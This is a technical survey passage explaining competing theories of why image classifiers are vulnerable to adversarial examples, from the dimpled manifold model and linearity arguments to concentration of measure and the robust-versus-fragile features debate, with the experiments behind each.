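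The remedies from the linear example also work here. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the off-manifold gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and changing the output by 1 takes a perturbation about as long as the input. Weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the gradient by the same $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. Melamed and colleagues also tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The distance to the boundary grew for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but barely changed for attacks within the 32 dimensions.

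Real pictures do not lie on a flat manifold. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the theorem requires the variance in the remaining directions to be exactly zero. A little variance may not matter much in practice, since weights learn very slowly in directions where the data barely vary. Curvature is a bigger problem. If the data lie on a circle, the direction that leads off the circle at one point runs along it a quarter of the way round, so training adjusts the weights in every direction of the plane. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem, along with deeper and convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so training changes the weights applied to a blank corner because they are also applied to the middle.

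### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel had already proposed an answer for curved manifolds in 2021, based on intuition and experiments. The first version of *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* makes three testable claims:

1. Natural images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space.
2. The decision boundaries of trained networks pass very close to this manifold.
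3. The gradient of the network's confidence is large and points roughly perpendicularly to the manifold.

The manifold can be thought of as a horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary between the two classes is a nearly horizontal surface that stays close to the sheet, not the winding vertical wall one might expect. In their account, shallow dimples take the boundary just below each cat and just above each guacamole.

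Shamir and colleagues start with a randomly placed boundary, where everything above it counts as a cat and everything below it as guacamole. Where the boundary passes well above the sheet, every picture counts as guacamole, so training pushes the boundary down at the misclassified cats and leaves it alone at the guacamole, which is already on the correct side. Where the boundary passes well below the sheet, training pushes it up at the misclassified guacamole. They compare the process to hammering a thin sheet of metal, with most of the blows driving it towards the manifold. Once the boundary is close, small bends are enough to get each picture on the correct side, provided that the output changes steeply in the vertical direction, which also makes the network easy to attack.

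In this model, an adversarial example is close to the original image because the decision boundary is close to that image, and a second small step past the boundary gives high confidence in the wrong class. A perturbation that changes the label to "guacamole" doesn't look like guacamole because it is perpendicular to the direction in which the guacamole pictures lie. Shamir and colleagues stress that one type of attack needs perturbations of similar length for many different images, which also fits the model. In their account, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which forces the boundary into sharper turns and may reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. They suggest that people are immune because human vision in effect projects each picture back onto the manifold, but they offer no experiment to support this.

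Transfer is harder to explain this way. The first version suggests that there is probably one best position for the boundary, and that different networks would all find it. But even in the room, a boundary that passes above the cats and below the guacamole, with the labels of its two sides swapped, would work just as well. With thousands of perpendicular directions, many more boundaries are possible. The revised version names transfer as the main open problem and says that the common shape of the manifold may help to explain it.

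The revised version also replaces the three claims with two. The first is that training brings the boundary close to the manifold and then forms the dimples. The second is that networks develop large gradients perpendicular to the manifold near the training examples. A two-layer network behaved this way when trained on points along a line in a plane, and when trained on points of a plane in three-dimensional space. Nobody can draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from the test pictures. The distance dropped quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further.

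That measurement fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the distance would also fall if the network became more sensitive in every direction. The revised version acknowledges that in high dimensions the boundary is already quite close before training. The way training reshapes the boundary may therefore explain less about CIFAR-10 than about the example of the room. Shamir and colleagues also tried to settle by measurement the separate question of whether real perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold.

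Published criticism of the model is scarce, though Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, disagreed with it in a video about the paper. The main competing explanation is that networks rely on fragile features of the data. According to an appendix in the revised paper, the two accounts are compatible, and the off-manifold directions may be the fragile features under another name. The revised paper similarly describes boundary tilting as what a small part of a dimpled boundary looks like up close.

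### Whether longer training removes the sensitivity

Haldar and colleagues object that the vulnerability Melamed and colleagues prove comes from stopping training early and starting with large weights. Once a two-layer network classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss makes its weights grow without limit, and the direction of the weights converges to a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs have no off-manifold part, the limiting direction has none either. In the linear example, the off-manifold weights left over from initialization stay at length 1 while the output grows, so an attacker needs an ever longer off-manifold step to change the classification.

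The objection is correct about the limit, but training may never get close to it. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so raising the output in the linear example from 1 to 10 takes roughly $e^9$, or 8,000, times as many steps as reaching 1 did. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent is similarly slow for a network with two hidden neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. It approaches the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining error after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

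The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary's position once each neuron responds to only one of the examples:

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the neurons' weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their biases, the constants added to their inputs. The numerator settles at a value set by the random start, while the denominator grows logarithmically with the number of training steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculated that the numerator ends above 1 in about 10% of successful runs. In those runs, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best one, which takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

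The whole input space in this problem is a line, so there are no off-manifold directions. The network also isn't fragile in the usual sense. With a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 10, the boundary is at 0.1, and an attacker still has to move the nearer example by 0.9. But the result makes arguments that appeal to the end of training less convincing, even for a tiny network.

Haldar and colleagues also propose a mechanism that would persist however long training continued. In their model, each class consists of several clusters of inputs, and each cluster has its own small random shift in every input direction, including those that carry no signal. A network can use these shifts to help identify the class, so training gives weight even to the directions without signal, whatever the initial weights were. This is closer to the overfitting Tanay and Griffin describe than to weights left over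 from initialization, because the data do vary slightly between clusters along the "off-manifold" directions.

For this model they proved upper bounds on how large a perturbation needs to be to succeed. As the codimension grows, the bound for off-manifold attacks tends to zero in the L-infinity norm. In L2 it levels off at about the same size as the bound for on-manifold attacks, or slightly above. Much of the L-infinity result therefore comes from spreading a perturbation of roughly fixed L2 length over more coordinates. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which suggests that the effect does not depend on what remains of the starting weights after training.

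Haldar and colleagues also tested real images by adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which increases the codimension without changing the distances between pictures. The wider the border, the smaller the L2 perturbation the attacker needed, until the effect levelled off. This is good evidence that useless dimensions make networks more vulnerable. But the border is identical in every picture, so it contains no information about clusters, and leftover weights explain the result at least as well as the mechanism Haldar and colleagues propose.

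Their second test used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, rescaled to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the manifold hardly changed (about 29 to 31 by one method), and the networks became easier to attack as the resolution rose. But the attacker had the same L-infinity budget at each resolution, which allows an L2 perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the added vulnerability came from the extra off-manifold directions and how much came from the larger total change.

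### Fragile solutions that do not need empty directions

Training can also produce a network that is fragile along the directions that separate the classes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data in $q$ clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and √d from the origin, so clusters with different labels are far apart and robust classification is possible. Frei and colleagues constructed a robust two-layer network in which each neuron responds to only one cluster. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

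Ordinary training does not produce that network because of its "implicit bias", the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Frei and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow heads towards a network that classifies new examples correctly but can be made to misclassify them by a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/q}$, provided that each label has a substantial share of the clusters. With 100 clusters, that is on the order of a tenth of the distance from the origin to a cluster centre. The result holds for any number of hidden neurons, so adding more does not help.

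A linear classifier shows why. Suppose its weight vector is $1/d$ times the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. An input at any centre gets an output of about +1 or −1, and only that centre's term contributes to it. But all $q$ terms contribute to the weight vector's length, which is $\sqrt{q/d}$. An attacker can use every term at once by moving the input slightly towards each cluster of the other class and slightly away from each cluster of its own. The trained network is not linear but has the same weakness.

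This mechanism does not depend on off-manifold directions, because the perturbation is a combination of the cluster centres, which distinguish the classes. The perturbed input may land in a gap between clusters where there are no training examples, but a nearest-neighbour classifier has the same gaps. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, changing that classifier's answer takes a perturbation of order √d. The perturbation that changes the trained networks' answers depends only on the data. It works on nearly every input and on every network that gradient flow can reach, so this mechanism explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which leftover weights cannot explain.

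Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when the clusters are exactly perpendicular, a finite number of gradient descent steps makes each hidden neuron's weights in such a network point along the average of the cluster centres in one class. This happens when the starting weights are tiny, so the remedy for leftover weights does not work here. The proof requires the input dimension to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, but the same pattern appeared in a test with 10 clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.

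Li and colleagues found a different remedy, which is to train the network to predict the cluster instead of the class. Each neuron then learns a single cluster centre, and the perturbation needed to change the class rises to order √d. More detailed labels do not guarantee robustness, since a fragile network can also predict every cluster correctly, but gradient descent finds the robust solution in this case.

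Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and sorting MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust on the two-way task than networks trained with only two. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels and still fail almost completely under PGD attacks. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine features in more complicated ways than averaging. If so, class labels may still be too coarse to separate those features.

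## The view that small changes add up in high dimensions

An attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. Some researchers think that having so many inputs makes networks fragile, whatever the training data cover. One argument is based on how a classifier adds up its inputs. Another is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, where nearly every point is close to any region of appreciable size.

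### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes the output by $w \cdot \eta$. To raise the output as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

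where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than ε, but the total grows with $n$.

Suppose a model has 3,072 inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and an attacker changes each input by ε = 8/255. Each change shifts the output by only about 0.0003, but together they shift it by 0.96 if their signs match those of the weights. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the typical total would be √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Matching the signs therefore shifts the output about 55 times as far with changes of the same size. This explains why a classifier can withstand strong random noise and still fail under a much weaker adversarial perturbation.

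Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks have the same weakness because their designers deliberately make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. FGSM relies on this near-linearity, and it works well. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it finds the worst possible perturbation exactly. With an ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of such a classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near a learned central point for each class, misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. The comparison supports the argument, although the RBF network was a weak classifier and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

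The argument may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A long enough perturbation works if it points even roughly along the gradient, so models with similar weights share adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. That fits their finding that when a linear model and a deep network were both wrong, they usually chose the same wrong digit. The RBF network agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of their shared errors.

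### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin object that the output also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the perturbation's effect and the original output stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 perturbation needed to make them misclassify 99% of the digits was 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

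They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 pictures of each class, a support vector machine gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To bring a picture from the black class to the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn its whole right half grey, and then a person could not tell the class either. If each pixel can change by at most 8/255, the attacker can make only about 6% of that change.

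This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it is safe because its large weights are all on pixels that differ greatly between the classes. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. A classifier becomes vulnerable when it puts much of its weight on pixels that barely differ between the classes, as one with a tilted boundary does. The sum shows how an attacker exploits such weights, but not why training would produce them.

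The effect of the number of inputs also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. In the worked example, the weight vector has a length of 0.55 and the perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74, which multiply to give the shift of 0.96. If the perturbation's L2 length were limited to 0.5, the shift could be at most 0.28 for any number of inputs, provided the weight vector kept its length. The number of inputs matters in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation because a fixed L-infinity limit allows a longer L2 perturbation when there are more inputs.

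*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply. Networks with the common ReLU activation divide input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its FGSM example would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the straight path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation, but the number of crossings does not measure how sharply the output bends at each one, and a function with many slight bends can still be almost straight. A single straight step is enough to fool most ordinary networks, so linearity seems to be a useful approximation.

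### The concentric spheres

The geometric argument relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, nearly all points lie close to any set that takes up a fair share of the space. The standard example is the surface of a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, so 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator, wherever the poles are placed.

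*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset made from two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre. Points in one class are at distance 1 from the centre and points in the other are at distance 1.3, with each class spread evenly over its sphere. A classifier can separate them perfectly by checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points.

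They then attacked it without leaving the data manifold. After each PGD step, they rescaled the point to its original length, so it stayed on its sphere and its true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The 0.18 is less striking given that the two classes are only 0.3 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the fully trained networks.

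Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close to most points. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a fixed error rate, the distance therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, a classifier would have to gather them in a single round cap at one pole. But in many dimensions, even a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

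In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at an average distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. The bound applies to any classifier, however it was trained.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks. They trained each of three designs four times on each of five training-set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The largest design had eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum, so the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. Explaining why adversarial examples exist for this dataset therefore means explaining why a network makes any errors at all.

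Missing data may still be the answer to that question. In 500 dimensions, 50 million points are sparse even on the manifold itself. A typical test point on the inner sphere is about 1.2 away from the nearest training point on that sphere, so the errors at a distance of 0.18 lie where there is no training data.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid given by $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right everywhere only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. The length of a typical point is spread over all 500 directions, so errors in the coefficients average out and the network classifies the point correctly. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point towards the directions whose coefficients are wrong. After training on a million points,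 most coefficients were out of range, although the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points. After training on 50 million points, every coefficient was in range and there were no adversarial examples. In another run, they started from a perfect network, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps as the average loss fell and the worst-case loss rose.

Real data do not follow the spheres' law closely. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a far more robust classifier with about the same accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues also placed a flat boundary across a direction in which the digits barely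 vary. It misclassified 0.01% of the digits but lay an average of 0.084 away from them, much like a tilted boundary. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also departs from the law, because it makes networks more robust but increases their errors on unaltered pictures.

### Errors under random noise

An accurate network may make almost no errors on clean images but more on images with heavy added noise. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that these errors might be related to adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and others argued for this connection in a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

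If the decision boundary is flat and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every input causes an error with probability μ, the boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ from the clean picture. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs, the noise typically has an L2 length of 5.5. If this noise causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 from the clean picture, well within the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for adversarial changes. A curved boundary could be farther from the clean picture, but the geometry of the normal distribution still guarantees that at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error.

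So networks can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. To push a flat boundary beyond a distance of 0.5, a network would have to misclassify fewer than one in three million noisy pictures. This connects errors under noise with errors under attack, but it doesn't explain what causes either.

### Theorems about all classifiers

Other researchers have tried to prove that every classifier must have adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known results, by Fawzi and colleagues. They showed that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples if a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed random numbers.

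Shafahi and colleagues considered inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a cube. They assumed that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question, and that the class's probability density never exceeds some number $U$. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

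$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For a class spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1. With an ε of 1.74, the L2 length of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation, the formula gives a probability above 99.999%.

The result holds even for a classifier that is right at every point of the cube. Such a classifier's answer can change only where the true class changes, so the altered input would really belong to the other class and would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem is relevant only if small perturbations do not change the true class. This is the case for photographs, but photographs are not spread evenly over the cube.

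### The reply from data in small volumes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its members in a tiny part of the space. Specifically, if a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 perturbations of up to ε, then some class has at least a share $1-\delta$ of its members in a region with a volume of at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

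A robustly classified input must lie at least ε inside the region assigned to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Trimming 0.01 from the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. A class can keep most of its members in such a small remainder only if they are tightly packed there. Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably packed this way, because people classify them robustly.

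Two classes could be tightly packed into the same small region, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. At least a share 1 − δ of each class must lie in its own region, and at most a share γ of each class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier with a robust error rate of at most δ + γ then exists. Roughly, it assigns each region, plus a margin of ε around it, to that region's class.

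They give an example on the unit sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of some point P, and its density rises so steeply towards P that its members' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only about 10% of class 1 over the boundary, and almost none of class 2. The impossibility theorem gives no information here because the density has no upper limit. If class 1 were instead spread evenly over its cap in 500 dimensions, nearly all of it would be within 0.01 of the edge.

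The earlier theorems hold for data that are spread out enough, and Pal and colleagues dispute only that they settle the question for natural images. Their own result shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a general way to find it. The concentric spheres, for example, have no volume, and a rule based on distance from the center classifies them robustly, but a network trained on 50 million points did not learn that rule.

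### Tests at different image sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly packed real image classes are. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its pictures vary, and calculated $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$. If λ stays the same as $n$ grows, the volume shrinks exponentially, but in their data λ rose. For VegSeed, a collection of vegetable seed photographs, the class average went from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

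These values make Shafahi and colleagues' formula useless for such images. With a λ of 0.80 and 3,072 inputs, $U$ is at least $10^{1067}$, and the guaranteed probability falls far below zero. The values of λ are uncertain, because each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, and the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the formula to be useful.

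They then tested whether networks become easier to attack as pictures get larger. Besides VegSeed, with 15 classes and 4,500 pictures, they used Food-30, with 30 classes and 15,000 pictures, and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the network must trace to one of ten image generators. They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network in four ways, making 192 networks in all. The four ways were normal training, adversarial training, training with JPEG compression applied to the inputs, and training with noise removal applied to the inputs.

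The study reports the mean squared change per input value that was enough for attacks to succeed 90% of the time against the most robust network at each size. The last two columns show this figure converted to a typical change per value, in steps of 1/255, and to a total L2 length.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Steps per value, 64 → 400 | L2 length, 64 → 400 |
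|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The change per value fell on every dataset, although the total L2 length rose. Distances between pictures also grow with resolution, by a factor of about six here, so the perturbations shrank relative to those distances. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, the mean squared change needed at 400 pixels was 2.3 to 3.9 times as large, averaged over the possible labels.

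Tanay and Griffin saw no such trend when they enlarged MNIST digits, but enlarging a digit adds almost no new detail. A photograph at 400 pixels contains fine texture that is absent at 64, and a network may rely on it. The effect could therefore come from the added detail rather than the number of dimensions. One type of network in the study, built on the image model CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before classifying it. When this network was trained normally, the mean squared change required still fell tenfold on VegSeed, even though the classifier always received the same number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the effect.

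### How vulnerability grows with the budget

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, asks how many more inputs become vulnerable when the attacker's budget rises slightly. Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold of $m$ dimensions, and the budget rises by a small amount $t$. Under certain regularity conditions, the newly vulnerable share of the data in each part of the manifold grows in proportion to

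$$t^{(m-d)/\beta}$$

up to constant factors. Here $d$ is the number of directions along the manifold in which the budget needed to change the answer is locally constant, and β describes how that budget rises in the other directions, with 1 for a linear rise and 2 for a quadratic one.

In the ordinary case, the necessary budget rises linearly in a single direction. Then $d = m-1$ and β = 1, so the newly vulnerable share is proportional to the extra budget. If the necessary budget rises linearly in three directions, β = 3, and doubling a small increase in budget makes about eight times as many inputs newly vulnerable. If it rises quadratically in one direction, β = ½, and the vulnerable share grows very steeply at first. This steep growth can start only at exceptional budgets, because the vulnerable share never falls as the budget grows, and a curve that never falls has a finite slope almost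 everywhere.

The exponent depends on the manifold and on how the decision boundary lies relative to it, not on the number of input dimensions. High input dimension can still matter by bringing the boundary closer to the data. In Huang's framework, the linearity argument describes the classifier's scores, and concentration of measure describes the distribution of the data. The theory is purely mathematical, and nobody has yet used it to measure these exponents in a trained network.

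## The view that networks rely on fragile and overlapping features

High-dimensional geometry may explain why a picture lies close to a decision boundary, but not why the same faint pattern makes several networks classify a picture as an ostrich. Some researchers think the explanation may lie in features, the properties of an input that a network responds to. One proposal is that the faint patterns do help predict the class, even though people cannot see them. Another is that networks represent features with so much overlap that changing one disturbs the others.

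### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A network will therefore use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

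$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature measures how far a picture lies along a single direction, in which the data have a standard deviation of σ. Scaling the feature to variance one divides it by σ, so a perturbation of L2 length ε can lower $y f(x)$ by ε/σ. Two such features that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, meaning that $y f(x)$ averages 0.5, are equally useful in ordinary training. If ε is 0.5 and σ is 5, an attacker can lower that average only to 0.4, so the feature is robust. If σ is 0.1, the same attacker can lower it to −4.5, and the feature then points to the wrong class.

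Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for boundaries that tilt into such low-variance directions, which would mean that those directions are useless for classifying new pictures. Ilyas and colleagues claim that the fragile directions also help with new pictures, and designed an experiment to show it.

### The mislabelled-training experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
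2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and run 100 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign that class.
3. Relabel the altered picture with the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a cat may now carry the label "deer".
4. Train a fresh network on the relabelled pictures alone, and test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

In one version the target class was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet that they had grouped into nine broad classes.

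| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed targets is the more surprising one, because a network that relied on the visible content of those pictures would learn a consistent but wrong rule, such as calling cats deer, and would get almost every test picture wrong. To score 43.7%, the fresh network must have learned something about real deer from pictures of cats, and the only trace of "deer" in those pictures was the perturbation. If perturbations were just quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about the test set from them.

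The same idea could explain transfer. Networks trained on the same kind of data pick up the same fragile features, so a perturbation that changes those features misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

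In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They altered a randomly chosen picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a training picture, then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on such pictures correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test pictures, and 21.9% under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, accuracy was 0% after ordinary training on the original pictures and 70.9% after adversarial training. Changing only the data therefore produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

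### Leaked features and adversarial "bugs"

At least some of the accuracy in the random-target version can come from robust features. PGD can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and when the targets are random, the visible content does not counteract that faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-target pictures, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. After training on the fixed-target pictures, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-target result still holds.

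*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a new network learns nothing useful from some other adversarial examples. Nakkiran modified PGD so that the perturbation had to fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the modified attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. Its examples produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

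Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with fixed targets, so that each class was labelled as the next one. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on the test set, and one trained on the modified examples reached 2.5%. The second network had learned the visible but wrong rule, and gave 75.9% of the test pictures the label of the next class. Nakkiran explains that the loss gradient has one component along the data manifold, which carries features of the target class, and a random component that leads off it. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The modified attack is meant to leave out the component along the manifold.

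In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data have no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test picture. The same network was robust after its first pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability here.

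In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that adversarial examples come only from useful features. They had claimed that such features exist, so networks would still be vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks and that training on them does not teach a network to classify ordinary data, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that use such features from those that do not, and calls the second group "adversarial bugs".

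### The dimpled manifold reading

One can also picture the mislabelled-training experiment on the sheet from *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, where the boundary passes just below each cat and just above each guacamole. The attack pushes the cats down through the boundary, where they are labelled "guacamole", and the guacamole up through it, where it is labelled "cat". The original boundary fits all the new labels and also sorts the unaltered pictures correctly, so a new network that learned the same boundary would do well on the test set.

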